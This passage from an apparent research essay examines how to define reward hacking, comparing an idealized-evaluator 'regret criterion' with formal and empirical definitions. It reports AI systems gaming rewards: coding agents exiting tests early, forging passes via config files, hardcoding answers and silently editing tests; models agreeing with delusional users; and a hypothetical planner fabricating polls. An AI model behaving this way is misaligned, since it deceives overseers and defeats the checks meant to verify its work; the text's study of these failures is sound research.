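A model can also report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reviews what the first one wrote. The two share one network, so the reviewer has direct access to the model's internal states. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, add a small set of trained weights that makes a model describe any hidden behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, such as giving harmful advice on one topic. Their method detected all seven behaviours they had implanted and gave about half as many false reports as the best earlier method, which missed some of the behaviours.

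These results are encouraging, but in each case the researchers planted the secret and so knew the right answer. The vault example is worrying because nobody can check the answer. Success with planted secrets is evidence that models contain readable knowledge they don't volunteer. It is weaker evidence that a tool will report a fact no person could have discovered, since a tool that had learned to report what its developers expected could also do well on these tests.

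*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the hidden knowledge without extracting it. During training, the developer tells the model how good the current oversight is, over a range of levels, and in deployment asks for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. If this works, the model itself predicts which rewards a better-informed evaluator would withdraw. But the developer still has to trust the model's idea of that evaluator, which training can correct only at the levels of oversight that people can provide.

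### Training models to confess

Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a *confession*, an account of how well it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and this reward was separate from the reward for the answer, which the confession could not affect. They found that the model often admitted misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

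Separating the two rewards avoids both failures of rewarding disclosure. In the essay example, A gets 9 for the copied essay whether or not it confesses, so it loses nothing by naming the book. It also gains nothing by having more to confess, because a truthful "I copied nothing" gets the same reward as a truthful admission. But someone must still judge whether a confession is honest, and this is much easier for admissions than for denials. B can check the book if A names it, but still has to search the library if A says it copied nothing.

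*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models only on admissions that are easy to check. It uses 385 high-school-level questions generated by GPT-4.1, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer, for a total of 770 examples. In each example, the user asks whether the previous answer was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. The hope is that a model trained to admit a wrong answer about chemistry will also admit a hidden objective. Training the vault's reporter on simple situations relies on the same hope, and this method can fail in the same way if the model learns to admit only what the user could have found out.

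Even perfectly honest confessions wouldn't stop A from copying, because the copied essay still earns 9 and the honest one earns 6. Under the regret criterion, B should not have given 7 of those 9 points. But if B takes them back whenever A confesses, A loses 7 points by confessing and again has a reason to lie. B can instead let A keep the points and use the confession to improve how it scores later essays, much as in Saunders's second proposal. This keeps A honest only as long as A cares about the reward for the current essay and not about how B will score later ones.

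## An evaluator who has reflected without limit

An evaluator can know everything the agent knew and still give the wrong score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Nothing in the contract is hidden, but even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. After one afternoon of reading, they may approve clauses they would reject after a year. In the fourth and most demanding version of the regret criterion, a reward is legitimate only if the evaluator would still give it after thinking for as long and as well as possible.

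The paper sets a similar goal for *amplified oversight*, its term for methods that use AI to help people judge AI. The feedback should be as good as that of a human who understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Understanding the reasons for an output is informed oversight applied to that output alone, which the paper considers somewhat less ambitious than informed oversight of everything a system does. Unlimited reflection would help tired raters, who may read every word of an answer and still assume that longer answers are better. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favor longer answers too.

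### Why set no limit

Suppose the lawyers get ten hours. Let $v_t(y)$ be the score they would give a contract $y$ after $t$ hours, and let $v_\infty(y)$ be the score they would eventually settle on, if they ever settle. Further thought would then withdraw

$$v_t(y) - v_\infty(y).$$

The lawyers give an honest contract a 7 however long they study it. In another contract, two clauses 800 pages apart together allow the other party to cancel whenever it likes. The lawyers need 12 hours to notice this, so they score the contract 9 after 10 hours but would score it 2 after 12. Training on the 10-hour scores favours the bad contract. A 20-hour limit would expose it, but not a contract whose trick takes 21 hours to find. If the criterion set the limit at 20 hours, it would count the reward for that contract as legitimate, even though the lawyers would withdraw it after another hour of study.

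This is a strong argument against any limit fixed in advance for all tasks, but it doesn't show that anyone has to think forever. There are only finitely many possible contracts of a given length, so if the lawyers would eventually settle on a score for each one, some finite time is enough for all of them. That time could be absurdly long, as it was for Christiano's evaluator with $10^{30}$ strings to try. "Unlimited" is best read as "for as long as this question needs". The argument also assumes that the system can find tricks beyond the evaluator's limit, which a weak system may not be able to do.

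Nobody can give a real evaluator that much time, so the paper proposes *debate* as a possible way to approximate the result. Two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output, and a human judges the exchange. If every argument has two possible replies and the debate runs for 30 steps, it could go $2^{30}$ ways, or about 1.07 billion. The judge follows only one of them, but a debater who plays well has taken the others into account. In theory, a judge whose working time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can use debate to settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, which most computer scientists think includes problems that such a judge couldn't solve alone.

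Dishonest debaters have ways around this. One is to assert a claim on some paths through the argument and deny it on others, since the judge sees only one path. A proposed remedy, cross-examination, lets a debater erase the opponent's memory of the context and demand a plain answer, which can then be used to show that the opponent contradicted itself. A harder problem is the *obfuscated argument*, which breaks a false claim into many sub-claims. Only one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. With 100 sub-claims, an honest opponent who has to pick one has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The paper treats this as an open problem, so even if the lawyers would eventually settle on a score, debate may not find it.

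The client's instructions mostly determine what a correct contract is, but it is less clear what makes a decision about a poem or a city plan correct. Some philosophers have answered that the correct decision is simply the one a suitably improved person would reach.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Roderick Firth developed a modern version of this idea in 1952. On his *ideal observer* theory, moral judgments are about how an ideal observer would react. According to EPFL's summary, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the theory from defining what is right in terms of an observer who already knows what is right, which would be circular. For the same reason, we can't define an idealized evaluator as one who knows which rewards are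 legitimate.

The regret criterion is about a particular evaluator's second judgment, while Firth's observer is nobody in particular, so the criterion has more in common with theories of what is good for one person. On the simplest of these, whatever I want is good for me, which fails if I'm misinformed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. John Stuart Mill suggested trusting the preferences of people who are fully acquainted with both options. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, the form of utilitarianism that Richard Brandt defended in 1979 defines utility as the satisfaction of the desires of one's fully informed self.

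Peter Railton's 1986 version turns the informed self into an adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the change with the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would like to work on a complicated mathematical problem, but that has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Railton's adviser instead considers the labourer's actual situation. On this view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning.

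David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desires should improve the desires first. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make something good for them, there is no independent fact for better desires to track. Sobel replies that the improvement is meant to help the person see the option accurately, since a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the taster's palate, keep hunger constant and vary the order of the flavours, all without knowing which flavour should be the favourite.

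Sobel's reply works well for rewards. The rater who gave a 9 to the drug-trial summary thought they were rewarding an accurate summary, but the model hadn't written one. However, the reply supports only improvements that give the evaluator a more accurate picture of the output. Unlimited reflection could also make the evaluator kinder or more adventurous, and those changes would need some other justification.

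### When learning changes the judge

Sobel had earlier criticized the approach, calling it "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives fairly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside. In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, there are two ways it could find out. It could live through the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect its experience of the later ones. Someone who remembers many first kisses can't find out what a first kiss is like for a person who has never had one. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but then it would reach separate verdicts at separate times, with no obvious way to combine them if they conflict.

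Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's informed self may also lack authority over their actual self. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Shemmer's summary of her argument, someone could learn what their fully informed self wants for them and object that this self isn't really them.

Similarly, suppose a reader gives an AI's detective story an 8. After reading every detective story ever written, the same reader has seen the twist 400 times and would give the story a 4. Some of what they have learned is about this story, such as how unoriginal it is, but the story didn't trick them into enjoying it. Calling half the reward illegitimate seems wrong if the aim was to please an ordinary reader, though it would be reasonable if the aim was originality.

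In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers one of Rosati's objections to full-information theories, that they identify people with their current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are among those motivations. If a hurried rater wishes to be more careful, the judgment of a more careful version of the rater already has some authority. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an informed self that never makes a mistake, a standard that agents following almost any moral theory would fail. An informed self with gaps can still judge better than the actual one.

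For most rewards, I think these replies would be enough if "fully informed" meant informed about the output. To check the drug-trial summary, the rater needs one report and some statistics, and will be much the same person afterwards.

The objection still applies when the value of the work depends on the evaluator's own history, as with the detective story or advice on whether to have children. In those cases, a lower score from the idealized evaluator may reflect how the evaluator has changed more than the quality of the output. It shouldn't count as a withdrawal unless the original evaluator could understand the reason for it.

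### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 Robert Shope described a mistake he called the *conditional fallacy*. Roughly, it means defining something by what would be true under a certain condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the thing itself. For example, people who know little have good reason to ask questions, but their fully informed selves would not. If everyone's reasons were the same as their fully informed self's, nobody would ever have a reason to ask anything. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes Sobel's warning that the reasons people have because they aren't ideal may "get lost or altered" in this way.

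The regret criterion can make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot explains to a pupil, in simple words, why dividing by a half doubles a number. The pupil gives the explanation an 8. An idealized pupil who already understands all of mathematics learns nothing from it and gives it a 1, but the seven-point drop is not evidence of reward hacking. Much of an AI's useful work, including warnings and reminders, is useful only because people have limits.

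The standard repair is Railton's move from the informed self's own wants to its advice. Write $V(y; F, n)$ for the value of an output $y$ as judged with information $F$ for someone with needs $n$, and mark the idealized versions with a star. The faulty test uses

$$V(y; F^*, n^*),$$

and the repaired one uses

$$V(y; F^*, n).$$

The second judgment then draws on everything the idealized pupil knows, but it is about what helps the actual pupil. The explanation keeps its 8 if it is correct and clear, but the score falls if it contains a subtle error that will confuse the pupil next year.

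Philosophers disagree about how much this repair changes. Southwood associates the *advice model* with Michael Smith and proposes a similar model for contractualism, which bases morality on what people would agree to. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the older "example model", on which we have reason to do what we would be motivated to do if we were rational. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model no longer captures the connection between reasons and motivation. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice model keeps this connection because the adviser is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology.

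Shemmer raises a more practical difficulty. The adviser needs some standard for giving advice. An informed self might want a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for the actual self, perhaps out of a perverse wish to see it suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and that is what the theory was supposed to define. An evaluator of AI outputs usually has a task to supply the standard. The pupil wanted to understand fractions, so the adviser can ask whether the explanation helps with that. If nobody has said what an output is for, the adviser has to decide, and the verdict will depend partly on that decision.

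### The same facts in a different order

Full information doesn't come with instructions about what to learn first. Suppose a hospice volunteer scores a letter that an AI has drafted for a man to send to his dying mother. His business has failed, but the letter tells her that it is doing well. The volunteer rates the letter 9 for kindness and 1 for honesty. If $w$ is the weight she gives to kindness, the overall score is

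$$9w + 1(1-w) = 1 + 8w.$$

She starts with equal weights, so $w = 0.5$ and the letter gets a 5.

She then reads two sets of interviews, both accurate. In one, families describe how glad they are that they kept bad news from a dying parent. In the other, patients describe how humiliated they felt when they discovered that their families had lied to them. Each set moves her halfway towards one view, $w = 1$ for the families' interviews and $w = 0$ for the patients'.

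| Order of reading | Weight on kindness | Final score | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families, then patients | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | 4 | withdraws 1 |
| Patients, then families | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625 | 6 | adds 1 |

The order also affects comparisons. Before she reads anything, a franker draft with 3 for kindness and 7 for honesty ties with the first letter at 5. The draft wins by 5.5 to 4 after she reads in the first order, but loses by 4.5 to 6 after she reads in the second.

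More reflection of the same kind doesn't help. If she keeps rereading the two sets in turn, her weight ends up alternating between one third and two thirds, and the letter's score between about 3.7 and 6.3, so there is no $v_\infty$ for her to reach.

An obvious reply is that the volunteer is biased. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes the effects of what people see first and last in its list of known biases that could distort ratings. If she noticed the most recent interviews influencing her too much, she could count her starting view and each set equally. Her weight would then return to 0.5 in either order, and the reward of 5 would stand.

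But the order of reading can also affect someone's view in ways she wouldn't consider a mistake. Suppose the first set a volunteer reads convinces her, and she then regards the second as a collection of unusual cases. The families-first volunteer stays at 0.75 and gives the letter a 7, while the patients-first volunteer stays at 0.25 and gives it a 3. Each can defend her reasons for discounting the other interviews, and each would approve of how she reached her view. Asking the idealized evaluator whether the reflection went well therefore doesn't help us choose between the two scores, because both volunteers would say yes.

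On many questions, people who learned enough might end up agreeing whatever order they learned it in, but nobody has shown that this is true of every question. Another option is to withdraw a reward only when nearly every reasonable order of reflection would lead the evaluator to withdraw it. A commenter on Gwern's essay makes a similar suggestion about well-being. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, and a theory needn't rank them any more than a definition of baldness has to classify every head. Averaging the scores from different orders is less attractive because it would give the volunteer's letter a 5 and hide the fact that neither order leads to that score.

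The order matters more if an AI is helping the evaluator reflect. An assistant can raise the letter's score by showing the volunteer the patients' interviews first and the families' last. Everything it shows her is true, but the letter gets a 6 instead of the 4 it would have gotten in the other order. Extra reflection is supposed to remove errors that a system can exploit, but a system that controls the order of reflection can use that reflection to raise its score.

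### Correcting only recognized errors

A more modest form of idealization corrects only what the evaluator already regards as an error. Bernard Williams's account of reasons is an example. Sobel explains that Williams only removed false beliefs, such as the belief that a glass of petrol contains gin, and didn't require full information. Gwern quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who thinks a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

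The modest rule still allows most of the withdrawals that matter when it is applied to rewards. The rater of the drug-trial summary already thinks a summary shouldn't leave out the main result, and the lawyers already think a contract shouldn't let the other side cancel at will. A tired rater who prefers a padded answer would probably admit, on seeing a shorter one with the same content, that the padding added nothing. But the detective story keeps its 8, because the reader never considered it a mistake to be unfamiliar with 400 other stories.

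In Shemmer's example, a person's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self now wants the actual self to convert too, but converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Shemmer proposes that the informed self should give only advice that the actual self could in principle reasonably accept. The actual self needn't understand the justification, as long as someone they have good reason to trust could. For example, a client who can't follow a contract could rely on a trusted lawyer who can.

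The modest rule fails to correct some bad standards. A rater might sincerely believe that long answers are better because they show effort, and still believe it after seeing the shorter answer. Under the modest rule, that rater would not withdraw the reward from a system that pads its answers. Under the unlimited version, the rater might withdraw it, if enough reflection would change the rater's mind. Developers could reduce the problem by allowing corrections in small steps, with the evaluator accepting each step before taking the next. But a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a view the evaluator would never have agreed to at the outset, so the final verdict would still have to pass something like Shemmer's test.

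The modest rule protects the criterion against appeals to an imaginary evaluator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an AI that plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout. It persuades the planners to adopt the design, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides complaints. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan but believes that they would agree "if they knew better". Yet in the same example, the system knows that people would object if they had all the relevant information. Facts alone wouldn't change the residents' minds, so the system must be counting on some further improvement in them. If the criterion allows unlimited reflection, the claim that they would agree is very hard to refute, because nobody can say much about what a highly idealized person would want. Under the modest rule, the system would have to identify a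 mistake that the residents are making, and they or someone they trust would have to recognize it as one.

The modest rule restricts which kinds of change count, not how long the evaluator can look for errors, so it doesn't bring back the ten-hour limit. A trick in a contract still makes the reward illegitimate if it takes 20 years to find, since the client would call it a flaw as soon as a trusted lawyer pointed it out. The hospice volunteer could also reflect for 20 years and come to care much more about honesty. If she made no mistake in her original scoring, the first letter would keep its 5, but her change in values would be a reason to score the next letter differently.

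## Definitions that do not ask what the evaluator would think

Under the modest version of the regret criterion, a system that pads its answers is not reward hacking if the rater sincerely prefers long ones. Other definitions avoid this result because they don't rely on a second judgment. Theorists usually compare the reward with a *true reward*, a function that represents what the designers want. Experimenters have to classify thousands of runs, so they tend to use a stricter test or a list of forbidden acts.

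### Corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function $C_s$ produces from the true one:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The reward in a state is corrupt if the observed reward differs from the true reward. One of the paper's examples is a robot that gets a high observed reward by standing in the shower. If the true reward for standing there is low, the observed reward is corrupt whether or not anyone would object to it.

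The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose the robot divides ten hours between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 an hour, and baking cakes, where it observes 0.5. In one possible world, the shower is really worth 0 an hour and baking is worth 1. In another, the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth 0, but the robot observes the same rewards. If it splits its time evenly, it earns 5 in either world, which is 5 less than it could have earned. Any other split leaves a bigger shortfall in one of the two worlds. The general proof pairs up worlds in the same way to show that no policy's worst-case regret, which here means the shortfall, can be less than half that of the worst possible policy.

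So the robot needs information from outside the reward signal about which rewards to trust. Its owner could provide it by making a second judgment, but so could an engineer who knows that water damages the sensor.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider Everitt and colleagues' observed and true rewards exactly analogous to a proxy and a true reward. Their own definition applies to two reward functions together. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

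$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return, so it is safe to optimize the proxy as hard as you like.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

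That holds only while the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. If it can also act at random, one possible policy is to clean the attic 60% of the time. This policy gets 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if all random policies are available, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward is the same for every policy.

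The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a biased coin at the start and then stick to one policy. An unhackable pair of rewards has a best policy and a worst policy in common. For any other policy, some mixture of these two matches its return under the first reward, and some mixture matches its return under the second. If the mixing proportions differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the other policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. The proportions must therefore be equal in an unhackable pair, so both rewards rank the policies in the same order. A harder version of the proof covers agents that can't toss a coin at the start. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for any finite list of policies that differ in the states and actions they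 visit.

The definition's main appeal is its guarantee, but almost no realistic proxy qualifies for it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on the dishwashing reward and very well on the true reward. That possibility alone makes the dishwashing reward hackable, even though no robot learning to wash dishes will solve climate change by accident.

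The definition also classifies reward functions, whereas the regret criterion classifies particular rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, which is a good reason to validate a trained system before deploying it. But this conclusion doesn't help a developer decide which of two highly rated summaries deserved its score.

### Proxies that stop working under pressure

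Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the strict definition leaves out what makes something a proxy. If a developer trained a system on the true reward multiplied by −1, the true reward would fall, but nobody would call that reward hacking, because the training signal was never a reasonable stand-in for the true reward. They also want a threshold, since a system that produces mediocre work hasn't necessarily hacked its reward.

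Both requirements are met by comparison with a *base policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which is ordinary behaviour of the kind the designers had in mind. A proxy $\tilde R$ must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy does worse in truth than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

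In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the researchers optimized for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps hardly moving.

This suggests keeping the trained policy close to the base policy, where the correlation holds. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde g$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

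$$g \ge \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the base policy's. Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and that training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.375, so the same gain on the proxy no longer rules out a loss.

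They tested the idea in five environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for the base policy and for policies trained on the proxy alone, with a $\chi^2$ penalty, and on the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | With penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
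| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five cases, training on the proxy alone produced lower true reward than the base policy, so the definition matches the researchers' intuitions. The results with the penalty slightly overstate its benefit, because they use the strength that worked best on the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

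*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which it describes as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version. The paper proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, so the repaired reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is close to the amended version of Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation, which also requires the policy to do worse than a reference policy. It disagrees with the regret criterion when the base policy is poor. Suppose a model's drug-trial summaries were worth 2 before training and are worth 3 afterwards, but raters now score them 9. An informed rater would withdraw six points from each summary, so this is reward hacking by the regret criterion. It isn't by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition,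 because the model has improved on its starting point.

### Where the true reward comes from

In the traffic simulation, the researchers could write down the true reward, the negative of total commuting time. They had no formula for a good chatbot answer, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They left the result of training the chatbot on its "true" reward out of the table because they found that enough optimization could hack that reward too. A true reward that a system can hack is only a better proxy, and people recognized the hack by comparing the answers with some further idea of a good answer.

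In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe the true reward as a hypothetical function "that we would be happy to optimize", which comes close to naming an evaluator. One of their true rewards scores replies to people with delusions, partly on whether the reply suggests talking to a human. But they say they wouldn't want a real system to maximize this reward.

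The theorems hold for any true reward, including the reward a fully informed evaluator would give, so none of this is an objection to them. If we use that reward, the two approaches are compatible, because the regret criterion specifies the true reward and Skalse's and Laidlaw's results describe what happens when a system optimizes something else.

For some tasks, such as stating whether a television has 8K resolution, the true reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An evaluator who saw the specifications and still rewarded a false claim about the resolution would be wrong, and a definition that uses the true reward classifies the case correctly regardless. For an essay or a piece of advice, these definitions merely shift the question from what counts as reward hacking to what the true reward function should reward, which somebody still has to decide.

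Even then, Laidlaw and colleagues' approach has the practical advantage of sparing judges the hardest part of applying the regret criterion, which is understanding the strange things an optimized system does. A developer can estimate $r$ by asking careful judges to re-score a sample of ordinary behaviour from the base policy. But the guarantee covers only policies that stay near the base policy, so it would be of little use for judging a system whose value lies in doing what nobody has done before.

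### A known exploit and two tests

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, needed a definition that a computer could apply to every program their agents wrote. They look for three known exploits. A program can end the test process early with a signal that means success, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. A submission $s$ is a confirmed hack if and only if

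$$D(s) \neq \emptyset, \qquad E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1, \qquad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0,$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of exploits that a detector finds in the code, $E_{\text{leaky}}$ is the ordinary test, which all three exploits can fool, and $E_{\text{strict}}$ is a test that blocks them. Each part covers a weakness in the others. The exploit may be present but never run, or the program may be correct anyway, in which case it passes the strict test. A program may also fail the strict test for some unrelated reason, and then the detector finds nothing.

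The researchers trained four open models on hard programming problems and rewarded them for passing the leaky test, which all four learned to hack. When the instructions described the exploits and prohibited them, hacking started later and was less common, but it didn't stop. The researchers then gave other models programs by two of the trained agents as examples. With ten examples from the agent that wrote configuration files, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When GPT-5.5 failed a problem and could revise its code after seeing the test failures, it hacked 24.9% of the time.

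They also worked out when a hack spreads along a chain of agents that learn from one another's passing programs. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of passing programs by roughly

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where $k$ is the number of examples an agent sees, $\theta_1$ is its chance of copying the hack when exactly one example contains it, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none do. With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% success rate, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25 and the hack spreads. An agent that solved 60% of problems would dilute it, because $\mathcal{R}$ would be about 0.83.

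The best argument for a definition like this is that two laboratories can apply it to the same program and get the same answer. It also rarely labels a legitimate program as a hack. The researchers read 400 confirmed hacks, half using the early exit and half the configuration file, and agreed with every label. That audit didn't cover always-equal objects, and it couldn't reveal hacks that the definition missed.

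The definition misses some reward hacks. A program that stores the expected answers and returns them passes both the leaky test and the strict one, because the two use the same inputs. Some of the trained models wrote such programs, and an evaluator who read the code would withdraw the reward. The gap also makes spread harder to measure, since a falling count along a chain of agents might mean that the agents had stopped cheating or that they had switched to a trick the definition doesn't cover.

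One of the study's results bears directly on the regret criterion. The researchers asked other models to review programs and reject any that cheated. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew the program had passed the leaky test. This information was true but made their judgment worse, which can happen when an evaluator learns an outcome but not how it came about.

### No correct, general solution

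Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied what agents do when the test is broken, using nine programming problems whose checkers rejected some valid answers or relied on faulty data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition. In some conditions they could read a policy against reward hacking, and in some they had an escalation tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer.

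The policy defines reward hacking as getting a passing score without "a correct, general solution", and suggests asking whether the approach would work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation. This is broader than Hu and colleagues' definition because it doesn't rely on a list of exploits. For example, it covers stored answers, which fail when the inputs change.

Gomez counted hacks by a different rule, however, based on what the agent did. A run counts as a hack if the agent hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files, even if its solution is correct. Agents hacked in 23.6% of runs with neither the policy nor the tool, 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. With a brief instruction not to hack, but without the policy document, the rate was 16.9%. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

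The two definitions often disagree about edits to the test files. Across the four main conditions, agents made such edits in 95 runs, and the submitted solution was correct in 70 of them. If we leave those 70 out, the rate of reward hacking falls from 15.3% to 3.6% instead of from 23.6% to 5.3%. The choice of definition therefore greatly affects how common reward hacking appears to be, but has very little effect on how well the policy and the tool appear to have worked.

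The regret criterion judges the solution and the edit to the test separately. An evaluator who learned that the checker was broken and the solution correct would have no reason to withdraw credit for the solution. They might still mark down the agent for changing the test without telling anyone, and agents disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 runs. Gomez's rule can't separate the solution from the edit, but nobody applying it has to establish whether a solution is correct before counting the run.

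### A definition for each environment

Biddulph and Carroll consider reward hacking to be any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. To measure it, they wrote a narrower definition for each of three environments with deliberately faulty rewards:

- *Hinted questions.* Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favours the hinted answer. Giving that answer is a hack.
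- *Delusions.* Users ask whether a delusional idea is true, and the reward favours agreement if the user trusts AI uncritically. Agreeing with such a user is a hack.
- *Word chains.* The model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticize its own chain. The grader reads the criticism and may mark the chain down, so leaving out frank criticism is a hack.

Researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with an optimizer that improves a model's written instructions without changing the model. A language model acting as a monitor then searched either the optimized instructions or the trained model's reasoning for a statement of the hack. Its *recall* is the share of hacked responses for which it found such a statement. Among models that hacked often, recall was higher for the instructions than for the reasoning.

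The size of the difference depended on the definition. In the delusions environment, the narrow definition counts a hack as stated only if the text describes judging how trusting users are and agreeing with the trusting ones. The broad definition counts any plan to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Moving from broad to narrow lowered recall sharply for the trained models' reasoning and modestly for the instructions. Part of the drop for instructions came from those that told the model to agree with *everyone*. They still produced behaviour that counted as hacking, but they no longer counted as stating the hack, so the monitor's apparent failures in those cases came from the change in definition.

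Recall also depended on which model applied the definition. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that using Claude Opus 5 as the judge instead of GPT-5 would raise recall on the reasoning of the most frequent hackers in that environment from 0.45 to about 0.75. The instructions would still do better, but a monitoring result means little unless it is reported with its definition and judge.

A general definition of hacking would save writing a new one each time. The researchers tested one by asking a model to use it to delete hacking advice from the optimized instructions. It defined a hack as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the task well. It worked about as well as the specific definitions for hinted questions and delusions. For word chains, the specific definition cut the hacking rate from 47.0% to 24.7%, while the general one cut it only to 43.4%. The model wasn't shown the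 users' request for a critique, so it had no basis for flagging the advice to leave one out, and kept it. An evaluator applying the regret criterion without seeing the user's request would make the same mistake.

### Two cases, eight verdicts

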